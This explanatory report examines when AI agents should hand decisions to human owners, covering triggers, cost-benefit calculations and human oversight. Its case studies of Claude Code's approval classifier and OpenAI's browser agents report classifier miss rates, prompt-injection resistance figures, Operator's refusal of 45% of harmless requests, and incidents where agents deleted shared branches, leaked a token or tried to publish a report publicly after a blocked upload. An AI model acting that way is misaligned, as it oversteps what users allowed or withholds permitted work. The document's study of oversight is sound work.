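# When AI Agents Should Hand Decisions to a Human Owner, and What That Person Needs to See

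## What a handoff to a human owner is, and the reasons for one

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools as well as producing text. While a chatbot can suggest how to word a refund letter, an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and send the letter. A survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) found that 41% of the companies surveyed let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. Each of those companies has to settle which decisions the agent may make alone, which must go to a person, and what that person needs to see to decide well. Much of the evidence on how people perform in that role is older than AI agents or comes from simpler software, such as programs that sort insurance claims, but it is still relevant because the person's role is similar.

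A handoff is the point where an agent stops work and a decision passes to a person. Software designers build handoffs into a system as checkpoints, which *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines as points where "execution pauses to obtain human permission, clarification, or other input". The person may be a human owner or a reviewer. A human owner is a named person who has the authority to make the decision and answers for its result. A reviewer checks a proposed action and may or may not have the authority to change it.

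Suppose an agent at a linen supplier proposes a $3,000 refund to a hotel chain after a late delivery. A clerk in accounts receives an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. The clerk can confirm that the delivery was late and the sum is right. The clerk also knows that the chain will soon decide whether to renew its contract, and thinks a free month of service would do more good than the refund. But the clerk can only allow or refuse the refund, and won't be asked to explain if the chain leaves. The account director could offer the free month and would have to explain the loss, so the director is the owner of the decision. If the prompt goes only to the clerk, the company has checked the details of the refund without putting the decision to its owner.

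### How a handoff starts

An agent's scope of autonomy is the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the amount it may spend without asking again. A handoff happens at the limit of that scope, when a fixed rule triggers it, the agent asks for it, or a person interrupts.

A fixed rule needs a trigger, which is a condition that requires a handoff, such as any refund above $500. The company writes the trigger down in advance, and ordinary software stops the agent whenever the condition is met. Luo and Leon-Garcia would keep such rules outside the agent, in a written specification that separate software enforces, so that compliance doesn't depend on the agent's self-restraint. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw, so a $500 limit would miss three $400 refunds to the same customer.

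An agent that can ask for help may catch an unusual case that no rule covers, but only if it notices that the case is unusual. An agent that has misread the situation may see no reason to ask. Human interruption doesn't depend on the rule-writer's foresight or the agent's judgement, but it requires someone who is watching and can stop the work partway. Stopping partway can also do harm. If an agent is stopped after cancelling the old supplier but before signing the new one, the company is worse off than if the agent had finished or never started.

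### Five reasons to pass a decision on

Companies have many local rules about who signs what. Most of the reasons behind them fall under five triggers.

| Trigger | Working definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material tradeoff | A choice between goals in which the amount at stake is large enough to matter to the organisation | An agent can keep a delivery date only by paying $90,000 for air freight |
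| Novel condition | A situation that neither the agent's tests nor its rules cover | A port closes, and the agent has only ever rerouted goods around bad weather |
| Strategic relationship | A tie to a customer, supplier or partner that is worth more than the transaction in hand | The late payer that an agent is about to send to debt collectors is the firm's largest customer |
| Legally consequential decision | A decision that changes someone's rights or duties, or exposes the organisation to legal liability | An agent is about to reject a job applicant |
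| Change of purpose | The work, its data or its results go to a use other than the one the owner approved | An agent that holds customers' addresses for deliveries is about to use them for advertising |

A spending limit covers only part of what makes a tradeoff material. An agent may well be able to handle a $90,000 purchase of the usual stock, because it is within budget and involves no conflict between goals. The air freight does involve a conflict, and the company has never told the agent how much punctuality is worth, so the owner has to rank the two goals.

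The other triggers are harder to turn into numbers. The value of a relationship rarely appears in the record of a transaction, so an agent that works from invoices will treat the largest customer like any other late payer unless someone has marked the account. A change of purpose can be invisible in each single step. The agent reads addresses and sends emails every day, and the problem appears only when somebody compares those actions with what the owner agreed to. Novelty is the hardest trigger to write a rule for, because conditions that someone could list in advance would not be novel. The triggers also overlap, so a dispute with a major supplier over a new kind of contract clause could set off four of them at once.

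### When a review pays for itself

Sending every decision to a person would satisfy every trigger but defeat the purpose of having an agent. A short calculation helps to decide which ones to send. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong, and *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through. Let *d* be the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that a review stops. Let *c* be the loss from the review itself, including the reviewer's time, the delay, and the good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

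Without a review, the company expects to lose *p* × *L* on each action. With one, it expects to lose *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on the errors that slip past, and it also pays *c*. Subtracting one from the other, the review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Two invented cases give a feel for the sizes.

| | $40 refund | $200,000 contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of error, *p* | 5% | 2% |
| Catch rate, *d* | 50% | 50% |
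| Cost of review, *c* | $4 | $150 |
| Expected saving, *p* × *d* × *L* | $1 | $2,000 |
| Saving minus cost | −$3 | +$1,850 |
| Error rate at which review breaks even | 20% | 0.15% |

Reviewing refunds isn't worth the cost, because even a perfect reviewer would save only $2 per refund and cost $4. For the contract, even a reviewer who catches only one in 25 bad contracts is worth having, since that saves $160 on average, just over the cost of the review. Both columns assume a 50% catch rate. A company should measure its own rate, as researchers have done for people who approve coding agents' commands.

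A trigger can make review worthwhile by raising *p*, the chance that the agent is wrong, among the cases that reach a person. Suppose a filter picks out the refunds that look strange, and the agent is wrong on 30% of them. Reviewing one of these now saves $6 on average and costs $4, even though nothing about the reviewer has changed.

The formula treats each action as separate, but agents often repeat the same mistake. If a company issues 10,000 refunds a month and one fault makes 5% of them wrong, it loses $20,000 a month. Checking every refund would cost $40,000. Checking a random 120 costs $480 and, at a 50% catch rate, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad refund, after which somebody can fix the fault. Reviewing a sample can therefore save money even when reviewing every action would cost more than it saves.

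*L* and *c* both need careful estimates. The price on a transaction may badly understate the loss. Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, describes agents that misread an ambiguous instruction and push bad data into dozens of other systems before any monitor raises an alarm. Blake also notes that a queue of exceptions can stretch a process from milliseconds to hours. So *c* depends on how much else the company sends for review, because each new trigger lengthens the wait for everything already in line.

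The idea of weighing an interruption against its expected benefit goes back at least to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program may take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment. The best choice depends on the probability and on the value of each outcome. Suppose a wanted appointment saves the user three minutes, an unwanted one wastes one minute, and a question takes 18 seconds. The program should then do nothing when the probability is below 10%, ask when it is between 10% and 70%, and open the calendar when it is above 70%.

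LookOut's user knows whether they want a meeting, so asking them always gets the right answer. But a company's reviewer may not know whether a contract is a good one, which is why the formula for reviews needs a catch rate.

### Where the calculation fails

An error rate has to come from a record of similar cases. For the contract above, review is no longer worth its cost once *p* falls below 0.15%, and a company needs about 2,000 contracts in a row without an error to be reasonably confident (at the usual 95% level) that the agent is that reliable. In a novel condition there are no similar cases, so the agent's old error rate describes a different situation. The reviewer's old catch rate does too, since the reviewer may never have seen such a case either.

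Not knowing *p* matters less when *L* is very large, because almost any error rate worth worrying about then justifies a handoff. It also matters less when somebody can undo the action. Blake considers it defensible to let an agent act alone if a script can reverse a bad result within seconds. In that case, *L* is so small that *p* hardly matters. The hard cases are unfamiliar ones where an error would cause a moderate loss and be difficult to reverse. The sensible course there is to hand over the decision because the condition is new, without pretending to know *p*.

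Some decisions belong to a person regardless of what the formula gives. A purchasing agent with a perfect record still has no authority to commit its company to a ten-year lease, because the board gave that authority to certain officers, who can lose their jobs if they use it badly. Several legal systems also require human involvement in some decisions about people, such as those on credit or hiring. The formula also counts only the company's own losses. When an agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant bears most of the harm, and very little of it is included in the company's *L*. A company that considered only its own costs would therefore review too few of these decisions, even if all its numbers were correct.

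### What the owner has to know

The catch rate depends heavily on what the person can see. The operating picture is everything visible to them at the handoff: the situation, the options, the evidence, the time left and the consequences of each answer. The theory behind it comes largely from aviation. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force, set out the standard account in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). Endsley distinguished three levels of situation awareness, from lowest to highest: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next.

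In the $200,000 contract example, an owner perceives the situation once they have seen the price, the length of the term and the exclusivity clause. They understand it once they realise that the clause would break an existing agreement with another supplier. To project what happens next, they need to know that signing will cost the company that supplier's discount from March, and that refusing will leave the warehouse empty in nine days. A prompt that shows only the contract and two buttons supplies the raw facts and leaves the owner to work out the rest, often in a few seconds, so they can read every word and still not know what they are agreeing to.

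People who have been passively watching a machine are less prepared to take over from it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, an early kind of decision software. When the software failed, those who had relied on it took longer to decide and were less aware of the situation. The task was small and the software far simpler than today's agents, but the problem is probably worse for an owner who last thought about a project on Monday and gets a question about step 212 on Thursday.

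A fuller message takes longer to read, which raises *c*, and a long enough one will go unread, which lowers *d*. Hospitals have worked for decades on what a handoff message should contain.

### Drawing the line where a person can see it

Even a well-informed owner cannot decide case by case whether each of a thousand tasks is safe to delegate, so people delegate by type, such as "personal travel" or "small refunds", based on features they can observe. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this kind of delegation, in which a person sees some features of a decision and a machine sees others. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and the person must either hand the whole category to the machine, which then acts without review, or keep all of it. They hand it over if they expect the machine to do better on average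 across that category. The penalty for a wrong action is the square of its distance from the right one.

Surprisingly, the agent that performs best on its own can perform badly when paired with a human. Greenwood and colleagues use the example of an agent that books flights, and some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Say that half of a user's trips are for business, and the right fare to accept on those is always $900 under company policy. The other half are personal, and the right fare is $300 when the market is soft and $500 when it is tight, which are equally likely. Only the user can tell which kind of trip it is, and only the agent can tell whether the market is soft or tight.

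An agent designed to be as accurate as possible over all trips will compromise between personal and business fares, accepting $600 in a soft market and $700 in a tight one. This is worse than the user's own guess for personal trips ($400, which is never off by more than $100) and worse than the user's exact knowledge of business fares, so the user never delegates. A second agent ignores business travel and accepts $300 or $500, depending on the market. Judged alone over all trips, its average penalty is twice as large. But the user hands it every personal trip and keeps every business trip, and together they make no errors. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the difference between the two designs in the joint performance of person and machine can be arbitrarily large.

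Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best design is NP-hard in general, which means no known method stays fast on every large case. The designer has to choose which set of categories the machine should be good at, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly as features are added. They do give efficient methods for some special cases, such as when the person or the machine observes only a few features. They also simulate what a company might do in practice: release an agent, see where people use it, retrain it for those uses, and repeat. This often produces a good delegate, but not always the best one. In the flight example, people wouldn't use the all-round agent, so a designer who began with it would have no usage to learn from.

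The model covers single decisions with known probabilities, and in it the person hands work to the machine. In a company, the agent usually hands work to its owner, but the same lesson applies. A boundary works only if whoever applies it can see the feature it depends on. An agent can't follow the instruction "Ask before doing anything that could upset a key customer" if its data doesn't show which customers are key. Similarly, an owner who tells an agent to handle "routine" contracts has set a boundary only if both of them can tell which contracts are routine.

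### What companies do now

In practice, many companies ban agents from deciding alone in certain areas. Blake wrote in December 2026 that the share of technology-sector leaders who had identified high-risk uses where AI may not decide alone rose from 22% to 67% in a single quarter, citing a survey released in October by KPMG, another large accounting and consulting firm. KPMG's own summary of its third-quarter survey, dated September 2026, reports that 49% of American companies across industries "have defined high-risk scenarios where autonomous AI decision-making is prohibited". For the technology sector, the summary mentions clear safeguards for higher-risk uses but gives no percentage. The 49% figure is safer to rely on. A 45-point rise is too large to be chance if the sample was about as large as the previous quarter's, which had 100 technology leaders, but a different mix of respondents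 could explain much of it.

The level itself is less surprising, because Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported 43% from an earlier KPMG survey with a different sample. A defined scenario is only a policy, and the percentages do not measure whether any software stops the agent when the scenario arises.

Other evidence points toward more caution. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys by the news site VentureBeat about changes to live software systems. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either let some of these changes through on automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Both figures combine companies that already do this with companies that intend to, so part of the fall may come from companies dropping plans they had not yet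 carried out.

KPMG has also asked business leaders who is accountable for business decisions that AI informs or carries out. *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports KPMG's second-quarter survey of 204 American business leaders at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of these, 32% named the chief executive or the executive committee, 34% another top executive, 14% the leader of a business unit, and 10% a central committee. A chief executive cannot make several hundred decisions a day, and a committee is not a named person. Unless these companies have also delegated the authority to decide, the people who receive the handoffs are reviewers, much like the clerk at the linen supplier.

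The most popular way to limit the risk from agents, which 52% chose, was to have a person validate outputs without overseeing each action or decision. That keeps *c* low, but an email the agent sends or a file it deletes along the way takes effect before anyone checks.

KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) asked the 100 technology leaders what leads people to override an AI output. Of these leaders, 51% said people do so when the output conflicts with legal or regulatory requirements, 45% when confidence or quality scores fall too low, and 40% when it exceeds a risk threshold the company has set. Fewer cited a difference in business judgement (29%), and 23% had no formal criteria. These answers include legal consequences, and risk thresholds can catch many material tradeoffs. Low confidence scores might catch some novel conditions, if the agent's confidence actually drops when it meets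 them. Strategic relationships and changes of purpose do not appear, unless someone's business judgement covers them.

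## Claude Code: approving every command

Claude Code is an agent for writing software, made by the AI company Anthropic. It reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, such as to run a test or delete a folder. Until August 2026, it stopped by default before most edits and commands to show the user an approval prompt. The user was usually the developer who had set the task, so the same person owned and reviewed the decision. Unlike the clerk at the linen supplier, the developer had the authority to choose another course and would suffer from a bad answer.

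The prompts guarded against the kinds of mistakes the agent had already made. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples from the company's incident log. The agent had deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared copy of a project after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Each time, it was pursuing the user's goal in a way the user hadn't intended.

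In March, users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By then, about half of command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March, hands most approvals to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the starting mode on every plan, except for organisations configured to handle American health records.

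### What the classifier judges

Claude Code applies fixed rules first. Users can list commands that always run, always need approval, or never run. Most edits inside the project folder need no approval, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. Most other actions that change something go to the classifier.

The classifier assesses what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Its rules cover irreversible destruction, sending data to outsiders, weakening security, and changes to shared systems. It interprets permission narrowly. If a user writes "clean up old branches", the agent is not allowed to delete branches on a shared server, because the user might have meant only local copies. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which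 a person at a prompt usually sees, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve an action it should block.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

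The user can also lift a block with a message that names the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) is too vague because it doesn't say which branch. An approval normally covers one action. An instruction such as "don't push" stays in force until the user withdraws it, but the software can lose it when condensing a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so it reduces the handoffs the agent would have started as well as those a rule would have triggered.

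In March, Anthropic published error rates for the classifier. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the sample excludes overstepping that neither caught.

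Anthropic accepted part of the 17% miss rate in exchange for fewer false alarms. The classifier's quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the bad actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Anthropic added a slower second stage to recheck whatever the first flags, which removed nearly all the false alarms but let more bad actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate, 81%, on deliberately ambiguous tasks, but cautions that this workload is not comparable with Anthropic's.

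### One dangerous prompt among the routine ones

Whether 17% is high depends on how many bad actions people miss. In August, Anthropic reported a study that measured this. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

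The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The overlap between the two sets of answers can be calculated from Anthropic's counts.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
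| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

The projects were artificial and the testers had nothing to lose, so a developer whose own database is at risk may well read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than the plausible mistakes in Anthropic's incident log. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect a change in who was left, because testers who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of those who reach the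 later ones.

Anthropic also sells the product that performed better in the comparison. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to approve every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Still, modest flaws in the study wouldn't close the gap. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch fewer than half as many as the classifier.

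### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

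Users chose their own mode, possibly according to the risk, so this wasn't a randomised test. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode to check each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work in which serious harm is possible, and could show more harm even if manual review were the better safeguard.

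The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the monitoring flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic could test which mode leads to less serious harm by randomly assigning modes to users who agree to it. Until then, the tester study is the better evidence, despite its artificial projects.

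### What one prompt is worth

The formula for when a review is worth the money shows the cost of the drop in attention. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous (*p* = 0.01%), a dangerous command causes a loss of $100,000 (*L*), and each prompt takes a minute of a developer's time, worth $1 (*c*).

| | Early in the session | After 50 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate, *d* | 17% | 5% |
| Expected saving, *p* × *d* × *L* | $1.70 | $0.50 |
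| Saving minus cost | +$0.70 | −$0.50 |

The prompt breaks even at a catch rate of 10%, so the same question about the same command is worth asking in the first few minutes but not later. Even the early figure probably overstates the prompt's value, because each prompt seems to use up some of the attention that later prompts need, and *c* doesn't include that.

A classifier that stops 89% of dangerous commands leaves an expected loss of $1.10 per command. A reviewer who then checked every command would have to catch 91% of the remaining dangerous ones to prevent $1 of that loss. The testers caught about 5%, which would prevent about six cents.

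The answer changes when the possible loss is much larger. If a mistake on a live system could cost $10 million, a person who catches only 5% of what the classifier misses still saves $5.70 per prompt. This agrees with Anthropic's advice that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some users also keep prompts for messages to other people. Vorwerck reports that a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to others. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, personally checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. The classifier's default rules mainly cover destruction, leaks and security problems, and a tactless message may involve none of these. These users have in effect added a trigger that protects relationships.

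### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes anything and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests.

Neither figure measures how often people catch dangerous actions. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of commands, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. The 13.6% in the tester study is better evidence of carelessness. A rejected plan may have been safe, because people use the "No, keep planning" option to ask for changes.

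The difference still suggests that people have more to contribute when they review a plan. Developers are well placed to judge whether a plan is what they wanted. When they review a command, they have to judge whether one line of code might do damage somewhere, perhaps for the hundredth time that day. At the rate above, spending five minutes on a plan also costs only $5, while reviewing the 100 commands that carry it out would cost $100. It would be sensible for people to review the plan and the few irreversible steps, and for software to check the rest.

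But a good plan doesn't guarantee good execution. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Someone or something still has to check the agent's actions, because an agent that meets an obstacle partway through may do something that wasn't in the plan, as when the failed upload led to an attempt to publish the report.

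People who think hard about a plan may also end up adopting the agent's preferences. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 analysts used a coding agent to analyse data and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know its preference had been assigned. On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

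The analysts weren't making mistakes, because both options were defensible. The dangerous commands in the tester study had a right answer, but many business decisions don't, such as whether to pay $90,000 for air freight to keep a delivery date. An owner could object to several details of an agent's shipping plan and still leave the main choice to the agent. The classifier's high score on commands isn't evidence that software should make that choice instead of the owner.

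### The irony of automation

Doctors at health insurers have signed denials in bulk, so programmers aren't the only people who approve things out of habit. The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined human operators in automated industrial plants. She observed that designers automated a process because they thought the operator was unreliable, then left the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate. They also expected the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

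People are bad at that kind of watching. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators who are made to keep a log can still write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less attention.

Taking over is difficult too. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may have lost them after a long time monitoring. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to learn. In manually controlled plants, operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to prepare, and probably needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong.

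Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the person monitoring a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task." If a company installs the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, a person can't check in real time whether it is deciding correctly.

Unlike someone watching a quiet control panel, a developer approving Claude Code's manual prompts sees something happen every minute. But the developer is still waiting for a dangerous command, which almost never comes. Auto mode removes most of the waiting but makes it harder to take over. Vorwerck reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. When the classifier blocks three commands in a row, the prompts return, and a developer who may not have looked at a command for hours has to judge one the classifier has just refused.

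Reading everything to stay prepared isn't realistic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all of their own agents' output.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve work instead of doing it have fewer chances to look for evidence or question assumptions, so they gradually lose the skills they need to review it well. Poor review could also affect the agent itself if a developer trains it on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will reward confident, simplified plans that are harder to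 review properly.

Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, and their evidence for lost skills comes largely from older automation, chatbots and users' own accounts. The tester study supports only part of the argument, because people don't forget how to read a command over 50 prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% probably reflects tiredness or habit. The cause affects the choice of remedy, since rest and fewer prompts can help with tiredness, but recovering a lost skill takes practice.

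They propose remedies for both problems. Reviewers can take breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. Companies can specify what an agent may do alone, and group related actions so that a person reviews them together. Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. This looks like a good remedy for the deference in the analysts' trial, although that trial didn't test it.

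Another remedy is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer notices. The tester study did this once per person. A company that planted 100 errors could estimate its reviewers' catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, and it could give a reviewer who missed one a break or more training. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system. Mitchell and colleagues are concerned that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results in performance reviews.

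They also recommend that whoever approves an action shouldn't benefit from its approval. Manual prompts in Claude Code don't meet this standard. The developer who answers them is the best-informed person to decide, but has a reason to say yes, because they want the task finished and refusing means more work.

One reply is that automated checks make most of this unnecessary, since the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did and doesn't get tired. Bainbridge accepted part of this argument in 1983, writing that an automatic alarm has to take over watching for unlikely abnormalities, but then asked who would notice when the alarm itself stopped working properly. Mitchell and colleagues think automated checks should supplement human review by handling matters that need no judgement. They add that better tools won't help a reviewer who is exhausted or unqualified.

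For single commands with a recognisable danger, the evidence favours the automated check. The check is weaker at judging what the user agreed to, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March were of this kind. When the software finds a danger, a developer could often say in seconds whether it was intended if the prompt said, "This will overwrite the shared history of the billing project. Did you ask for that?" But the classifier's first stage flagged about one ordinary action in 12, and a developer asked about every one would probably soon go back to approving them without reading.

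## OpenAI's agents: consequential actions and changes of purpose

OpenAI's first browser agents used a simpler method than Claude Code's classifier. They always needed the user's approval for certain types of action, such as purchases and messages. Operator, released in January 2025, looked at screenshots of web pages and clicked and typed as a person would. ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025 and could also run code and read from services such as Google Drive. A list of action types is easy to state, and OpenAI could test how well its agents followed it, but it doesn't cover why an agent acts. Limiting an agent's purposes requires a scope of autonomy, which sets out what the work is for.

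Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI had discussed both approaches in a 2023 paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They proposed that some actions should need a person's approval, and that agents should behave cautiously by default when the user hasn't stated a preference. In one of their examples, an agent asked to help with a Japanese cheesecake buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A rule about large purchases would stop this agent, and so would a rule about purpose, because the user didn't ask for a trip.

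### Which actions need approval

To draw up its list, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. The *Operator System Card* (2025), the product's safety report, gives the example of buying shoes. Searching for shoes is harmless, but completing the purchase could leave the user with the wrong pair, so Operator should ask first. It should also ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

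The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy of Operator's system prompt (its standing instructions) in January 2025, as Willison (2025) noted on his blog. The text, reproduced in *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, requires the agent to ask before "the final step of any task with external side effects", including purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments and messages, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. The user therefore gets roughly one question per task, once the details are settled, whereas Claude Code's manual mode could produce dozens in a session.

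For some steps, OpenAI's agents needed the user to do more than approve or refuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a takeover mode, in which the user types passwords and payment details and the agent takes no screenshots of them. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent also required supervision through a "watch mode", which paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Once ChatGPT agent had logged in to an email or bank account, it stayed in watch mode for the rest of the task. Watch mode ensures that someone is present, but the plant operators Bainbridge described failed to notice what was on their displays even though they were present.

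The agents were also supposed to refuse some tasks outright. For Operator, these included trading stocks, banking transactions and decisions on job applications. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) adds gambling, buying regulated goods, and using highly sensitive personal data to make decisions about someone's housing, employment or credit. When an agent refuses, the user has to do the task as well as make the decision. Operator also wrongly refused 45% of the harmless requests in a standard test set, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

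### How often the agents asked

OpenAI first measured how often Operator made mistakes without any safeguards. It ran the agent on 100 prompts that resembled what users might ask for, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: it sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice removed labels from many emails at once, ordered a wrong food item, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

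OpenAI then tested whether Operator asked for confirmation when it should. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked 92% of the time. Needless questions don't affect this measure, called recall, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. If an agent takes ten consequential actions and has a 92% chance of asking before each one, it has a 57% chance of taking at least one without asking.

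For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published a comparison with two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and the other on a later model, o3.

| Share of test cases in which the agent did the right thing | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked before a consequential action | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused a high-stakes financial task, such as an account transfer | 92% | 98% | 89% |
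| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a web page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted an attack that required it to fetch private data and send it out | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The rate of asking hardly changed. OpenAI says that 91.0% is an underestimate because the test marked many correct cases as failures. For the actions OpenAI considered critical, the rates were 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to who can access a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

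But the type of an action is only a rough guide to how much harm it could do. The misdated medication reminder could have been the most harmful of Operator's five serious errors, yet it was not a transaction, a permission change or a message. A company that copies OpenAI's list might have the same problem if, for example, an agent enters the wrong renewal date for an insurance policy in a calendar and the policy lapses.

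The fall in refusals from 98% to 89% also matters because confirmation can't make up for it. The person who confirms the transfer is the one who asked for it, so they might notice a wrong account number, but they won't object to the transfer itself.

### Asking is only half of a review

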